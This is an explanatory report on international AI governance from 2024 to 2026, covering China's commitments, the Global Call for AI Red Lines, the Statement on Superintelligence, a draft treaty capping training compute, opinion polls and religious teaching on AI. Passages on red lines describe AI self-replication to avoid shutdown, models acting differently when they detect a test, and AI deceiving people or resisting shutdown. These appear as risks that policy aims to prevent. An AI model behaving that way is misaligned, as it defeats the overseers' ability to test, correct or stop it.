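| Subject | What China has undertaken | Level |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Signed the founding agreement with 28 other countries | A treaty, but about cooperation |
| Help for developing countries | Promised training places, regional centres and weather warnings | Political commitment |
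| Nuclear weapons | Agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people should control the decision to use them | Political commitment |
| Loss of control | Put the danger into Xi's speech and the safety frameworks | Official wording |
| Testing by AI companies | 22 companies signed voluntary safety commitments by July 2025 | No government commitment |

The promises to developing countries are the easiest to check, since anyone can count training places. The company commitments are much vaguer. They include preventing risks in "frontier fields", but as Concordia AI pointed out, the text does not define those risks, and the companies' published accounts of what they do are generic.

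The frameworks' guidance on loss of control may affect how China regulates AI. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, and the committee began work on a formal standard for grading AI risks ten days after it published the second edition. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, told Chinese state television that regulators may treat the third edition as a benchmark, although it is not mandatory (the interview appears in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

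By August 2026, however, no Chinese leader had publicly named a level of capability at which development should stop, or offered to let foreigners inspect a Chinese laboratory. Ding had said in Davos that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. China risked little by making that offer while Washington refused global rules of any kind, and the offer would be tested only if the Americans agreed to talk.

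## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Many of them had also signed the scientists' Beijing statement, which listed five red lines, but the new appeal was much broader. Its organisers hoped that a group of willing countries could open negotiations even if the great powers held back.

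### The launch and the signatories

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, started the campaign. Its co-organisers were The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The work took seven months, though CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, recalled that some colleagues had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris summit in February.

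The organisers released the Call in the opening week of the General Assembly, when presidents and foreign ministers gather in New York. The Assembly had created its AI panel and dialogue four weeks earlier. On the campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers proposed that the panel write a brief on which red lines scientists could verify, and that the dialogue hold a worldwide consultation.

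Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Call at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting that morning. She asked governments to "end Big Tech impunity through global accountability", The Verge reported in *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. Her announcement put the campaign on the UN's programme and presented the Call as a matter of corporate accountability as well as AI safety.

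The Global Call for AI Red Lines' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By November CeSIA counted over 300 people, including 12 Nobel laureates, and by mid-2026 the website listed more than 90 organisations. Andrew Yao and other senior Chinese scientists signed, as did the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted.

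### What the Call asks for

The text begins by saying that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and worsen several dangers: engineered pandemics, disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people (including children), threats to security, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. The second paragraph, on loss of control, says that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively yet were gaining more autonomy, and that many experts expected "meaningful human control" to become increasingly difficult.

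The signatories asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that would hold all providers of advanced AI to the same thresholds. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading companies had promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, but each chose its own. The signatories wanted the common red lines in operation by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

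The Call does not contain the word "extinction". Segerie said the organisers hesitated over it for a long time and left it out because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed otherwise. They thought "losing meaningful human control" was more concrete and would come before most of the worst outcomes.

The Call does not specify any red lines either. Segerie thought including even one would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project", and the core team was unsure about the wording. The organisers put examples on the website instead, and said scientists and diplomats would have to work out the actual lines. By mid-2026 the website listed ten examples, including two on children's safety and mass persuasion that the organisers had added after the launch.

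| Example of what states might ban | Kind | Precedent the organisers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Use | US-China agreement of 2024 |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | None |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | UNESCO recommendation of 2021 |
| Posing as a human without disclosure | Use | None |
| Generating child abuse material or manipulating minors | Use | None |
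| Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion | Use | None |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | None |
| Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation | Behaviour | Scientists' Beijing statement |
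| Systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control | Behaviour | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 |

### How a red line would work

A red line can ban people from using AI in a certain way, or ban a behaviour by the AI system itself, even if its user asks for it. Both kinds of ban need a definition, a measurable threshold, a method of verification and a consequence for violations. Each of these takes a lot of work, as the example of self-replication shows.

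A red line against AI self-replication first requires a definition of self-replication. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends setting separate boundaries for clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. A program that breeds thousands of candidate solutions inside one computer is clearly acceptable, while a model that copies itself to a rented server to avoid being shut down is clearly unacceptable. In between, a company might give an AI agent standing permission to start extra copies of itself when work piles up, and regulators would have to decide whether that counts as explicit authorisation. The article still describes self-replication as easier to define than "power-seeking", because copying is an identifiable event, whereas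 a system might gather computing power for a harmless purpose.

The proposed ban covers any system capable of replicating, so regulators have to decide how much capability is too much. Testers could place a model in a sealed simulation of the internet and count how often it completes the whole sequence of obtaining its own weights, renting a server, installing itself there and staying online. Whether a system crosses the line can depend on the test. The title of a December 2024 paper stated that frontier systems had already "surpassed the self-replicating red line". Segerie, using a different threshold, replied that the paper showed replication was possible in principle, but that the systems of 2025 could not yet do it at full scale on the internet.

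Verification is harder still, because the developer would have to prove that its model stays below the threshold. Suppose regulators accept a chance of no more than one in 10,000 that a model will replicate in any one trial. The developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a single replication to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is that low. This also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but outsiders search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The OECD site's article concludes that the developers of many current language models probably could not prove compliance, and argues that developers who cannot do so should change their model's design. For checks between countries, the organisers suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear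 sites.

The last element is the consequence of a breach. A regulator could refuse to license a model whose developer had not proved its case. If the model was already in use, the operator would have to shut down every copy, and the company could be fined or lose its licence. But a model that has crossed this line may have copies that nobody can find, so the check before release matters far more than the penalty afterwards. It is also unclear what other countries should do if a government tolerates a breach. *AI Red Lines*, the research agenda that CeSIA published in November 2025, left this open and mentioned responses ranging from taxes to "severe protective actions".

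Impersonation is much simpler to ban as a use. If a company uses a chatbot to phone pensioners and pose as a bank clerk, nobody needs to measure the model's capabilities. One undisclosed call breaks the rule, a recording proves it, and a court can fine the company. The same voice software can still be used for audiobooks. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell and eight others wrote six months before the Call, explains that rules on uses typically rely on penalties after a violation, while rules on behaviour may also need requirements in advance.

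States could also treat impersonation as a behaviour and require that a system never claim to be human, whatever its user tells it. The developer would then have to show in advance that no prompt could make the system do so, and regulators would have to decide whether the rule applies when a novelist asks for help with dialogue.

### A broad coalition and its cost

The Call's list of dangers gave people with very different concerns a reason to sign. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu could support it because of unemployment, Ressa because of disinformation, and Hinton and Bengio because of loss of control. The everyday harms also made the appeal more concrete, since some had already happened. The organisers' press release described recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI as early glimpses of far greater dangers.

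This breadth made the Call less precise. Mass unemployment is among the dangers, but none of the ten examples would prevent it, and a red line that would is hard to imagine because no single act by an AI system causes it. Russell and the other World Economic Forum contributors had proposed that a good red line should be clearly defined, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but they admitted that several of their own examples did not meet these criteria. Countries define discrimination differently because they protect different groups. Even advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective help depends on what the user already knows.

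Supporters could also use "red lines" to mean different policies. Before the UN's Geneva meeting, the digital-rights group Global Partners Digital (2026) wrote that there was broad agreement on several red lines, naming biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems. A government could ban all of these and still let its laboratories build superintelligence.

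The campaign's examples of red lines do not include superintelligence. A reader of the launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, asked whether leaving it out would make the subject seem less serious. Segerie answered that the red line on self-improvement was meant to stop the systems that would lead to superintelligence. The reader pointed out that laboratories already used AI in much of their research, so a ban would have to specify how much automation it prohibited.

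Companies had begun to do this, but in different ways. Under its safety framework, OpenAI would halt further development until adequate safeguards existed if AI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold was two years' worth of average growth in effective training compute within one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase. CeSIA wanted to merge the two into a minimum standard, which would be a real red line on the way to superintelligence and far more specific than anything in the Call.

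### Objections and the organisers' answers

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the appeal's vagueness and noted that the organisers had left the details, "kinda the hard part", to governments. Segerie answered a similar criticism online by comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation, where regulators accept some small probability of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year. He argued that having a number is useful even though it is arbitrary. This argument supports setting an arbitrary threshold better than it supports setting none. Nuclear engineers can also estimate how often a valve or pump will fail, whereas CeSIA's own research agenda called the state of the art in AI risk modelling "bad".

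The organisers agreed with critics that promises would not be enough. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told reporters that the companies' own policies fell short of real enforcement, and that an independent global institution "with teeth" would eventually have to define and monitor the red lines. A reader of the launch post objected to the organisers citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, since the Soviet Union had secretly violated it. The organisers replied that this was why the Call mentioned verification and enforcement. By mid-2026 the website also cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. It is a better precedent, but inspectors can count shells much more easily than they can measure a model's capabilities.

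The deadline left governments only 15 months. The organisers argued that technical and political room for action was shrinking, and cited forecasts, collected by Google DeepMind, that AI might be able to spread across the internet by itself as early as late 2025. Their goal was more modest than the text suggests. According to the website, a suitable result for the end of 2026 would be a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers, neither of which would put enforced red lines into operation. CeSIA's research agenda cited cases in which the world went from a credible threat to a treaty in under two and a half years. These precedents support the argument for urgency but make 15 months look too short.

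The World Economic Forum contributors had written that red lines were a starting point and did not cover every kind of bad behaviour. A list of prohibitions would not make everything else legal, because existing laws on fraud or product safety would still apply. But a company could cite a narrow treaty to oppose further rules, or stop just short of a threshold and call its model safe.

CeSIA acknowledged that some red lines might do more harm than good. It gave the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI at first considered too dangerous to release in full. CeSIA thought in hindsight that a ban on models at the level of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. This risk supports the decision to leave the wording to specialists, and it means a future treaty would need a way to revise its thresholds.

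### Governments' reactions and the follow-up

On 24 September Bengio told the UN Security Council about the Call. António Guterres, who spoke before him, did not mention it but asked again for a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026. By Segerie's count, almost all Council members favoured regulation or red lines, but his examples from China and France were mainly about weapons that operate without human control, a much older subject at the UN. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported that members disagreed over whether governance should be central or national, and the United States rejected central control outright.

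The organisers presented the Call the next day at AI Safety Connect, an event at UN headquarters. Officials from Finland, South Korea, Singapore and India spoke at the opening, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. They talked about human rights law, prosperity, public trust and wider access, and none of them endorsed the Call in their reported remarks.

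Over the following months the organisers held workshops in five countries, six in all, and dealt with diplomats from more than 20 countries. They reported that the same six risk areas came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging but weak evidence of international agreement, because the campaign ran the workshops and its published examples already covered most of these subjects.

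The best-documented workshop took place in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of AI companies and national safety institutes, discussed possible red lines. Some noted that AI already helped to train other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. Many warned that red lines without technical verification could become purely symbolic. Participants broadly preferred gradual steps to waiting for a treaty. These steps included putting red lines into government purchasing rules and writing model laws that countries could adapt. One proposal was for governments to license independent auditors, whose findings could lead to a company losing its permission to operate.

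The campaign had hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the declaration they signed was mainly about spreading AI. Specialist bodies did more. UNESCO's network of civil-society and academic groups set up a subgroup on red lines, and in March the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways AI could help people misuse chemistry. The organisers also counted Vice President Vance among the leaders who supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris. In their account of the campaign up to mid-2026, they do not name any government that had agreed to negotiate.

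## The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines left superintelligence off their list of examples. A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a petition solely about superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing it until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared on the day of the launch.

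### What the sentence asks for

In one sentence, the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is both "strong" public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

Governments would presumably have to impose the prohibition, but the sentence does not mention them or say whether one country should act alone. Because the ban covers development, it would apply before a company sold anything. A rule that covered only release would come too late if a system escaped during testing. But "development" is vague. Several companies have said they intend to build superintelligence, so a strict reader could count the training of their current models, while a lenient one would count only the final step in building it.

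The scientific condition requires that superintelligence "will be done" safely, so proof that safe superintelligence is possible would not be enough. Scientists would also have to trust the people building it. The condition about the public makes the decision political as well as technical, since voters could refuse even a safe system, for example because it would take their jobs. Stuart Russell, who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That accurately describes only the scientific condition, because public support is not a safety measure, and aviation regulators, for example, do not require it before approving a new aircraft.

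The institute's 2023 letter set a clear threshold, GPT-4, and called for a six-month pause that would have stopped work already under way. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) recalled that Silicon Valley did not heed it. The new text has no threshold and no date, so companies could keep releasing models while insisting that none was superintelligent. However, it shifts the burden of proof to the builders, because the ban would last until they had persuaded other scientists and the public, whereas the 2023 pause could have ended without researchers learning anything.

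### The signatories

More than 700 people had signed the statement by its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but also Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the Vatican's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti. Prince Harry, Richard Branson and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak brought publicity. The scientists who signed included Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, who had all taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

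The Future of Life Institute wrote that the petition was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that many people hold an opinion and each knows that the others hold it. For this purpose, the range of signatories matters more than their number. A Republican who worries about AI may keep quiet for fear of sounding like a Democrat, and seeing Bannon's name next to Rice's makes it easier to speak up.

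The signatories' concerns varied. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, used the shared-threat framing almost word for word, calling AGI "a common challenge for all of humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". A petition can unite such people more easily than a negotiation could, because they don't have to agree on what to give up.

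The institute's lists of notable signatories include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none of those companies' chief executives. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, which included no call to stop any work.

Members of the public could sign too. By the evening of 22 October the institute had reported more than 15,000 signatures. Future of Life Institute's newsletter of 1 November, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the figure at almost 65,000, and its *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) put it above 120,000 on 1 December. The total includes 5,000 signatures from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The 2023 letter had collected a little over 30,000.

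### What the poll measured

Alongside the petition, the institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, which Bryson Gillette conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64 per cent opposed developing "superhuman AI" under current conditions. This figure includes the 30 per cent who said that nobody should ever develop it and those who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the pollsters classed 16 per cent as ambiguous.

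Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI. It said that many researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks, that proponents promised "enormous benefits" and that critics warned of "extreme risks". The survey also asked respondents to rate reasons for and against development, including human extinction, and anyone who did this before choosing a policy would have had the danger in mind. The option of waiting until AI was safe was also easy to pick, because its wording mentioned no drawbacks.

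Answers to the other questions suggest that many people were agreeing to whatever sounded responsible. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73 per cent support, and an immediate pause had 64 per cent. Yet regulation "like software", presumably much lighter, was more popular than the pause, so well over a third of the sample must have supported both kinds of regulation.

The pollsters also reported more opposition among people who knew more about AI. Of those who scored high on a quiz, 72 per cent were opposed, against 49 per cent of those who scored low. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI could already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who follow warnings about AI would know this, so the choice of questions partly explains the link between knowledge and concern. Respondents who described themselves as experts were more favourable to development than average.

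Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, said the poll showed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He got that figure by subtracting the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. The remaining 95 per cent includes about 11 per cent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business, and everyone whose answer was ambiguous or unsure.

Independent polls asked different questions and found less alarm. In a survey of 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6 per cent thought AI very or extremely risky for society. That question was about AI in general, so the result can't confirm or refute the 64 per cent. A closer comparison is a YouGov poll of March 2025, cited in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In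 that poll, 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race, whereas in the institute's own poll 66 per cent called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. These results are compatible, because people can consider extinction a good reason to stop without expecting it to happen.

The campaigners later polled 1,004 likely voters on the Statement's demand. In that March 2026 poll, 69 per cent agreed with it and 9 per cent disagreed, according to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Most Americans favour caution when asked, but the polls do not show that they would base their vote on it or make sacrifices for it.

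### Banning something that nobody can define

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the petition did not explain how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied, according to the Center for AI Safety, that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details. Within months, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, presented a detailed draft treaty as an illustration of what the prohibition could look like in practice. The petition probably did not prompt it, since MIRI had long wanted such a halt and parts of the text describe the situation in mid-2025.

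The institute used two definitions of superintelligence. The petition describes AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release describes AI that outperforms them at "most". A system that was better than anyone at mathematics, programming and law but poor at judging people might meet only the looser definition. Developers also discover what a model can do only after training it, so a prohibited system would already exist by the time they identified it.

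Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting what goes into a model rather than judging the result. Their main measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The table also estimates how long a hidden group of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would take to complete each size of training run, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty | Time on 16 hidden chips |
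|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |

Anyone could keep up to sixteen such chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the large data centres, to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

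The upper limit is low. Two models available in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as many operations to train. People could keep using them, but nobody could train another general model on that scale. Scher and colleagues defend this safety margin by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Their reasoning is sound, but it means that a workable ban on superintelligence would also stop the development of much AI that is not superintelligent, which a person signing a one-sentence petition might not expect.

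Limits on chips alone would also become less effective over time. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would then take 10²², and the 16 hidden chips could train it in about a week. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this work, and they want governments to interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers.

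### Who could lift the ban, and who would ignore it

The Statement does not specify who would judge whether there is "broad scientific consensus". The ban would continue if scientists stayed divided, so those who believe superintelligence can never be safe could keep it in force indefinitely. Enthusiasts could get the ban lifted by choosing the judges, for example by filling a panel with researchers who consider the extreme dangers speculative. Requiring broad rather than unanimous consensus limits the power of a few holdouts but does not prevent a biased panel.

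Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete tests. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The tests also require strong controls against misuse, a single development project under global monitoring, and agreement that the alignment methods work on superintelligence. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty. In practice, those two governments would then probably hold the veto, and it is not obvious how the public of any other country would give or withhold its buy-in.

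Scher and colleagues accept that a ban obeyed only by careful countries would give careless ones the lead. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose that the two countries bring in all the others, using access to permitted AI as a reward and sanctions as a penalty. If a country still persisted, they would allow "other means" of disrupting its work, which could include sabotage or force. They also concede that leaders who suspected a secret project might one day have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

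Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, gives a different reply in "Control Inversion", a study published a month after the petition. "Control Inversion" argues that superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it, so anyone who cheated would gain nothing. If governments believed this, the treaty would need little enforcement. But a government that expects to stay in control, as Aschenbrenner thought a careful democracy could, still has a reason to cheat. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether leaders believe the technical warning, and better inspections would only partly help.

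Countries without frontier laboratories would have some leverage. In September 2026, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) urged every country to license AI companies before they develop or release a system, and to bar companies from its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. A country could do this without waiting for the United States and China. But it would lose access to useful products, and a company it barred could still develop superintelligence for customers elsewhere.

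### The price of enforcement

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that government officials could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They also expect inspections to leak sensitive information, the United States to give up its lead, and industry and financial markets to bear losses. They answer that the United States already inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence.

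The comparison depends on superintelligence being near. If it is, a few intrusive treaties seem a small burden compared with such a concentration of power. If it is decades away, governments would be using the new powers for decades before the danger arrived. Scher and colleagues still want to act early, because chips are spreading and a halt must come before companies train models that can do most AI research themselves. After that, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how companies train new ones, which would require even more invasive monitoring.

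### The "pro-human" campaign of 2026

While MIRI worked out the details, the petition's organisers sought more supporters. In early January 2026 they invited about 90 church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive organisers to a hotel in New Orleans. None of the guests knew who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published on 4 March, which sets out 33 principles on subjects such as children's chatbots, privacy, monopolies and criminal liability for executives.

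The declaration includes the October 2025 demand under the heading "No Superintelligence Race", with one small change. Scientists must now agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, which is easier to satisfy than the original "will". By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration, among them Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, endorsed only the declaration's "spirit" and its five general themes, and added its own statement about jobs and bargaining rights, which does not mention superintelligence.

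The change of subject had a practical reason. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, had found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the finding in April. By then the institute had begun an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced the campaign, which had a budget of up to $8 million and covered Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Florida, the first state government to work with the institute in this period, also chose a more immediate danger. In March, its agencies agreed to help the institute train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions.

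The new campaign also recast the threat as one that companies pose to people. The declaration describes companies as running a "race to replace" people, and Aguirre called the movement an immune response to Silicon Valley. Buzan and Wæver had suggested that appeals on behalf of humanity fail because they lack a clear opponent, and this campaign supplied one. That made it easier to persuade American voters, but the framing is no longer quite that of a shared threat, because a fight between citizens and companies in one country gives Washington and Beijing no particular reason to cooperate.

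The Center for AI Safety kept closer to the international version. In autumn 2026 it was collecting signatures for Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. The petition, promoted by popular video makers, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". This demand is milder than prohibition but, unlike the Statement, specifies the means.

### The response in Washington

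In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. He also appeared on a panel with Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who advises China's State Council, and welcomed reports that Trump and Xi would discuss AI safety at their coming summit, according to Responsible Statecraft. On 3 September he announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. His proposal goes further than the Statement, which set conditions for lifting its ban.

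Twelve days later Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the institute had organised to make Congress work faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Sanders had arranged a briefing for the next day on the dangers of AI, with Hinton, Tegmark and the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI that same day, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

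The institute's role in these events is clear because it ran the assembly and Tegmark, one of its co-founders, was among the briefers. The petition's effect is harder to separate from that of the summer's AI break-ins, which had given senators a fresh reason to worry. The campaign had won attention and a proposed bill, but CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* noted that President Trump still wanted AI development to accelerate.

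## Religious leaders on AI: human dignity and human survival

Several faith leaders signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, but religious teaching on AI in these years was mostly about harm that people already suffer. It started from human dignity, the worth every person has regardless of ability or usefulness. On this view, a company or government wrongs people when it uses AI to treat them as data or as a means to its own ends. Campaigners against superintelligence argued from human survival, warning that AI might kill everyone or permanently take power away from people. Religious leaders used both arguments, which sometimes lead to different policies.

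### Pope Francis at the G7 and the signing in Hiroshima

On 14 June 2024, Pope Francis addressed G7 leaders in southern Italy, becoming the first pope to attend one of the group's summits. In the full text of his speech (Holy See Press Office, 2024), he called AI "an exciting and fearsome tool". He read out only part of the five pages because speakers had little time, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*.

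One of Francis's examples was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software uses past data to predict what someone will do, and Francis objected that people can change. He also said that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. According to Vatican News (2024), he concluded that "political action is urgently needed" to direct human creativity rather than stifle it.

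Francis took human control to mean that a judge or a soldier makes the decision. This would not prevent loss of control over AI, and neither would the review of automated decisions in the UN's first AI resolution.

A month later, on 9 and 10 July, religious leaders met in Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge that sets out principles such as transparency, inclusion and reliability. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, had launched it in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counted 11 world religions and 16 new signatories. They included Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís as well as Jews, Christians and Muslims, according to the USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024).

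The Vatican academy organised the event with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interreligious relations. The four partners also presented a Hiroshima Appeal, which addressed the danger of war. According to the Holy See Press Office's summary, they asked people to use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet, and urged states to settle their disputes peacefully so that all armed conflicts would end at once.

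Francis asked the participants to show the world that they were united in wanting to protect human dignity "in this new era of machines". Dignity is a convenient basis for such an agreement because the signatories do not need to agree on where it comes from. Christians and Jews say that God created people in his image, while most Buddhists do not believe in a creator. The drawback, as with the UN's consensus texts, is that a principle 11 religions and several technology companies can accept is unlikely to stop any of those companies from doing what it had planned.

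### *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican addressed superintelligence in January 2025 in *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education. The officials wrote that many researchers hope to build AGI, that some expect it to reach superintelligence, and that others fear this could "one day eclipse the human person".

Much of the note distinguishes human intelligence from artificial intelligence. In people, intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others. AI is intelligent only in a functional sense, because it produces results that would take intelligence if a person produced them. The officials concluded that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but does not have "the ability to think". This conclusion does not rule out superintelligence. A chess program can beat every human player without thinking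 in the Church's sense, and a system could also plan cyberattacks or resist being shut down without doing so.

The officials wrote that the risk of extinction "demands serious attention", but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" was how malicious people might misuse AI. They raised extinction in connection with weapons, reasoning that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of destruction on a large scale. In the usual account of loss of control, by contrast, a system that nobody built as a weapon becomes dangerous because it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The note calls AI "an extension of human power", and anyone who thinks of AI as a tool will naturally worry most about who uses it.

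The note also contains a religious objection that would apply even to a harmless superintelligence. The officials wrote that people who turn to AI as a greater being with which to share their existence and responsibilities risk making a substitute for God. They added that humanity would then really be worshipping itself and would become "enslaved to its own work".

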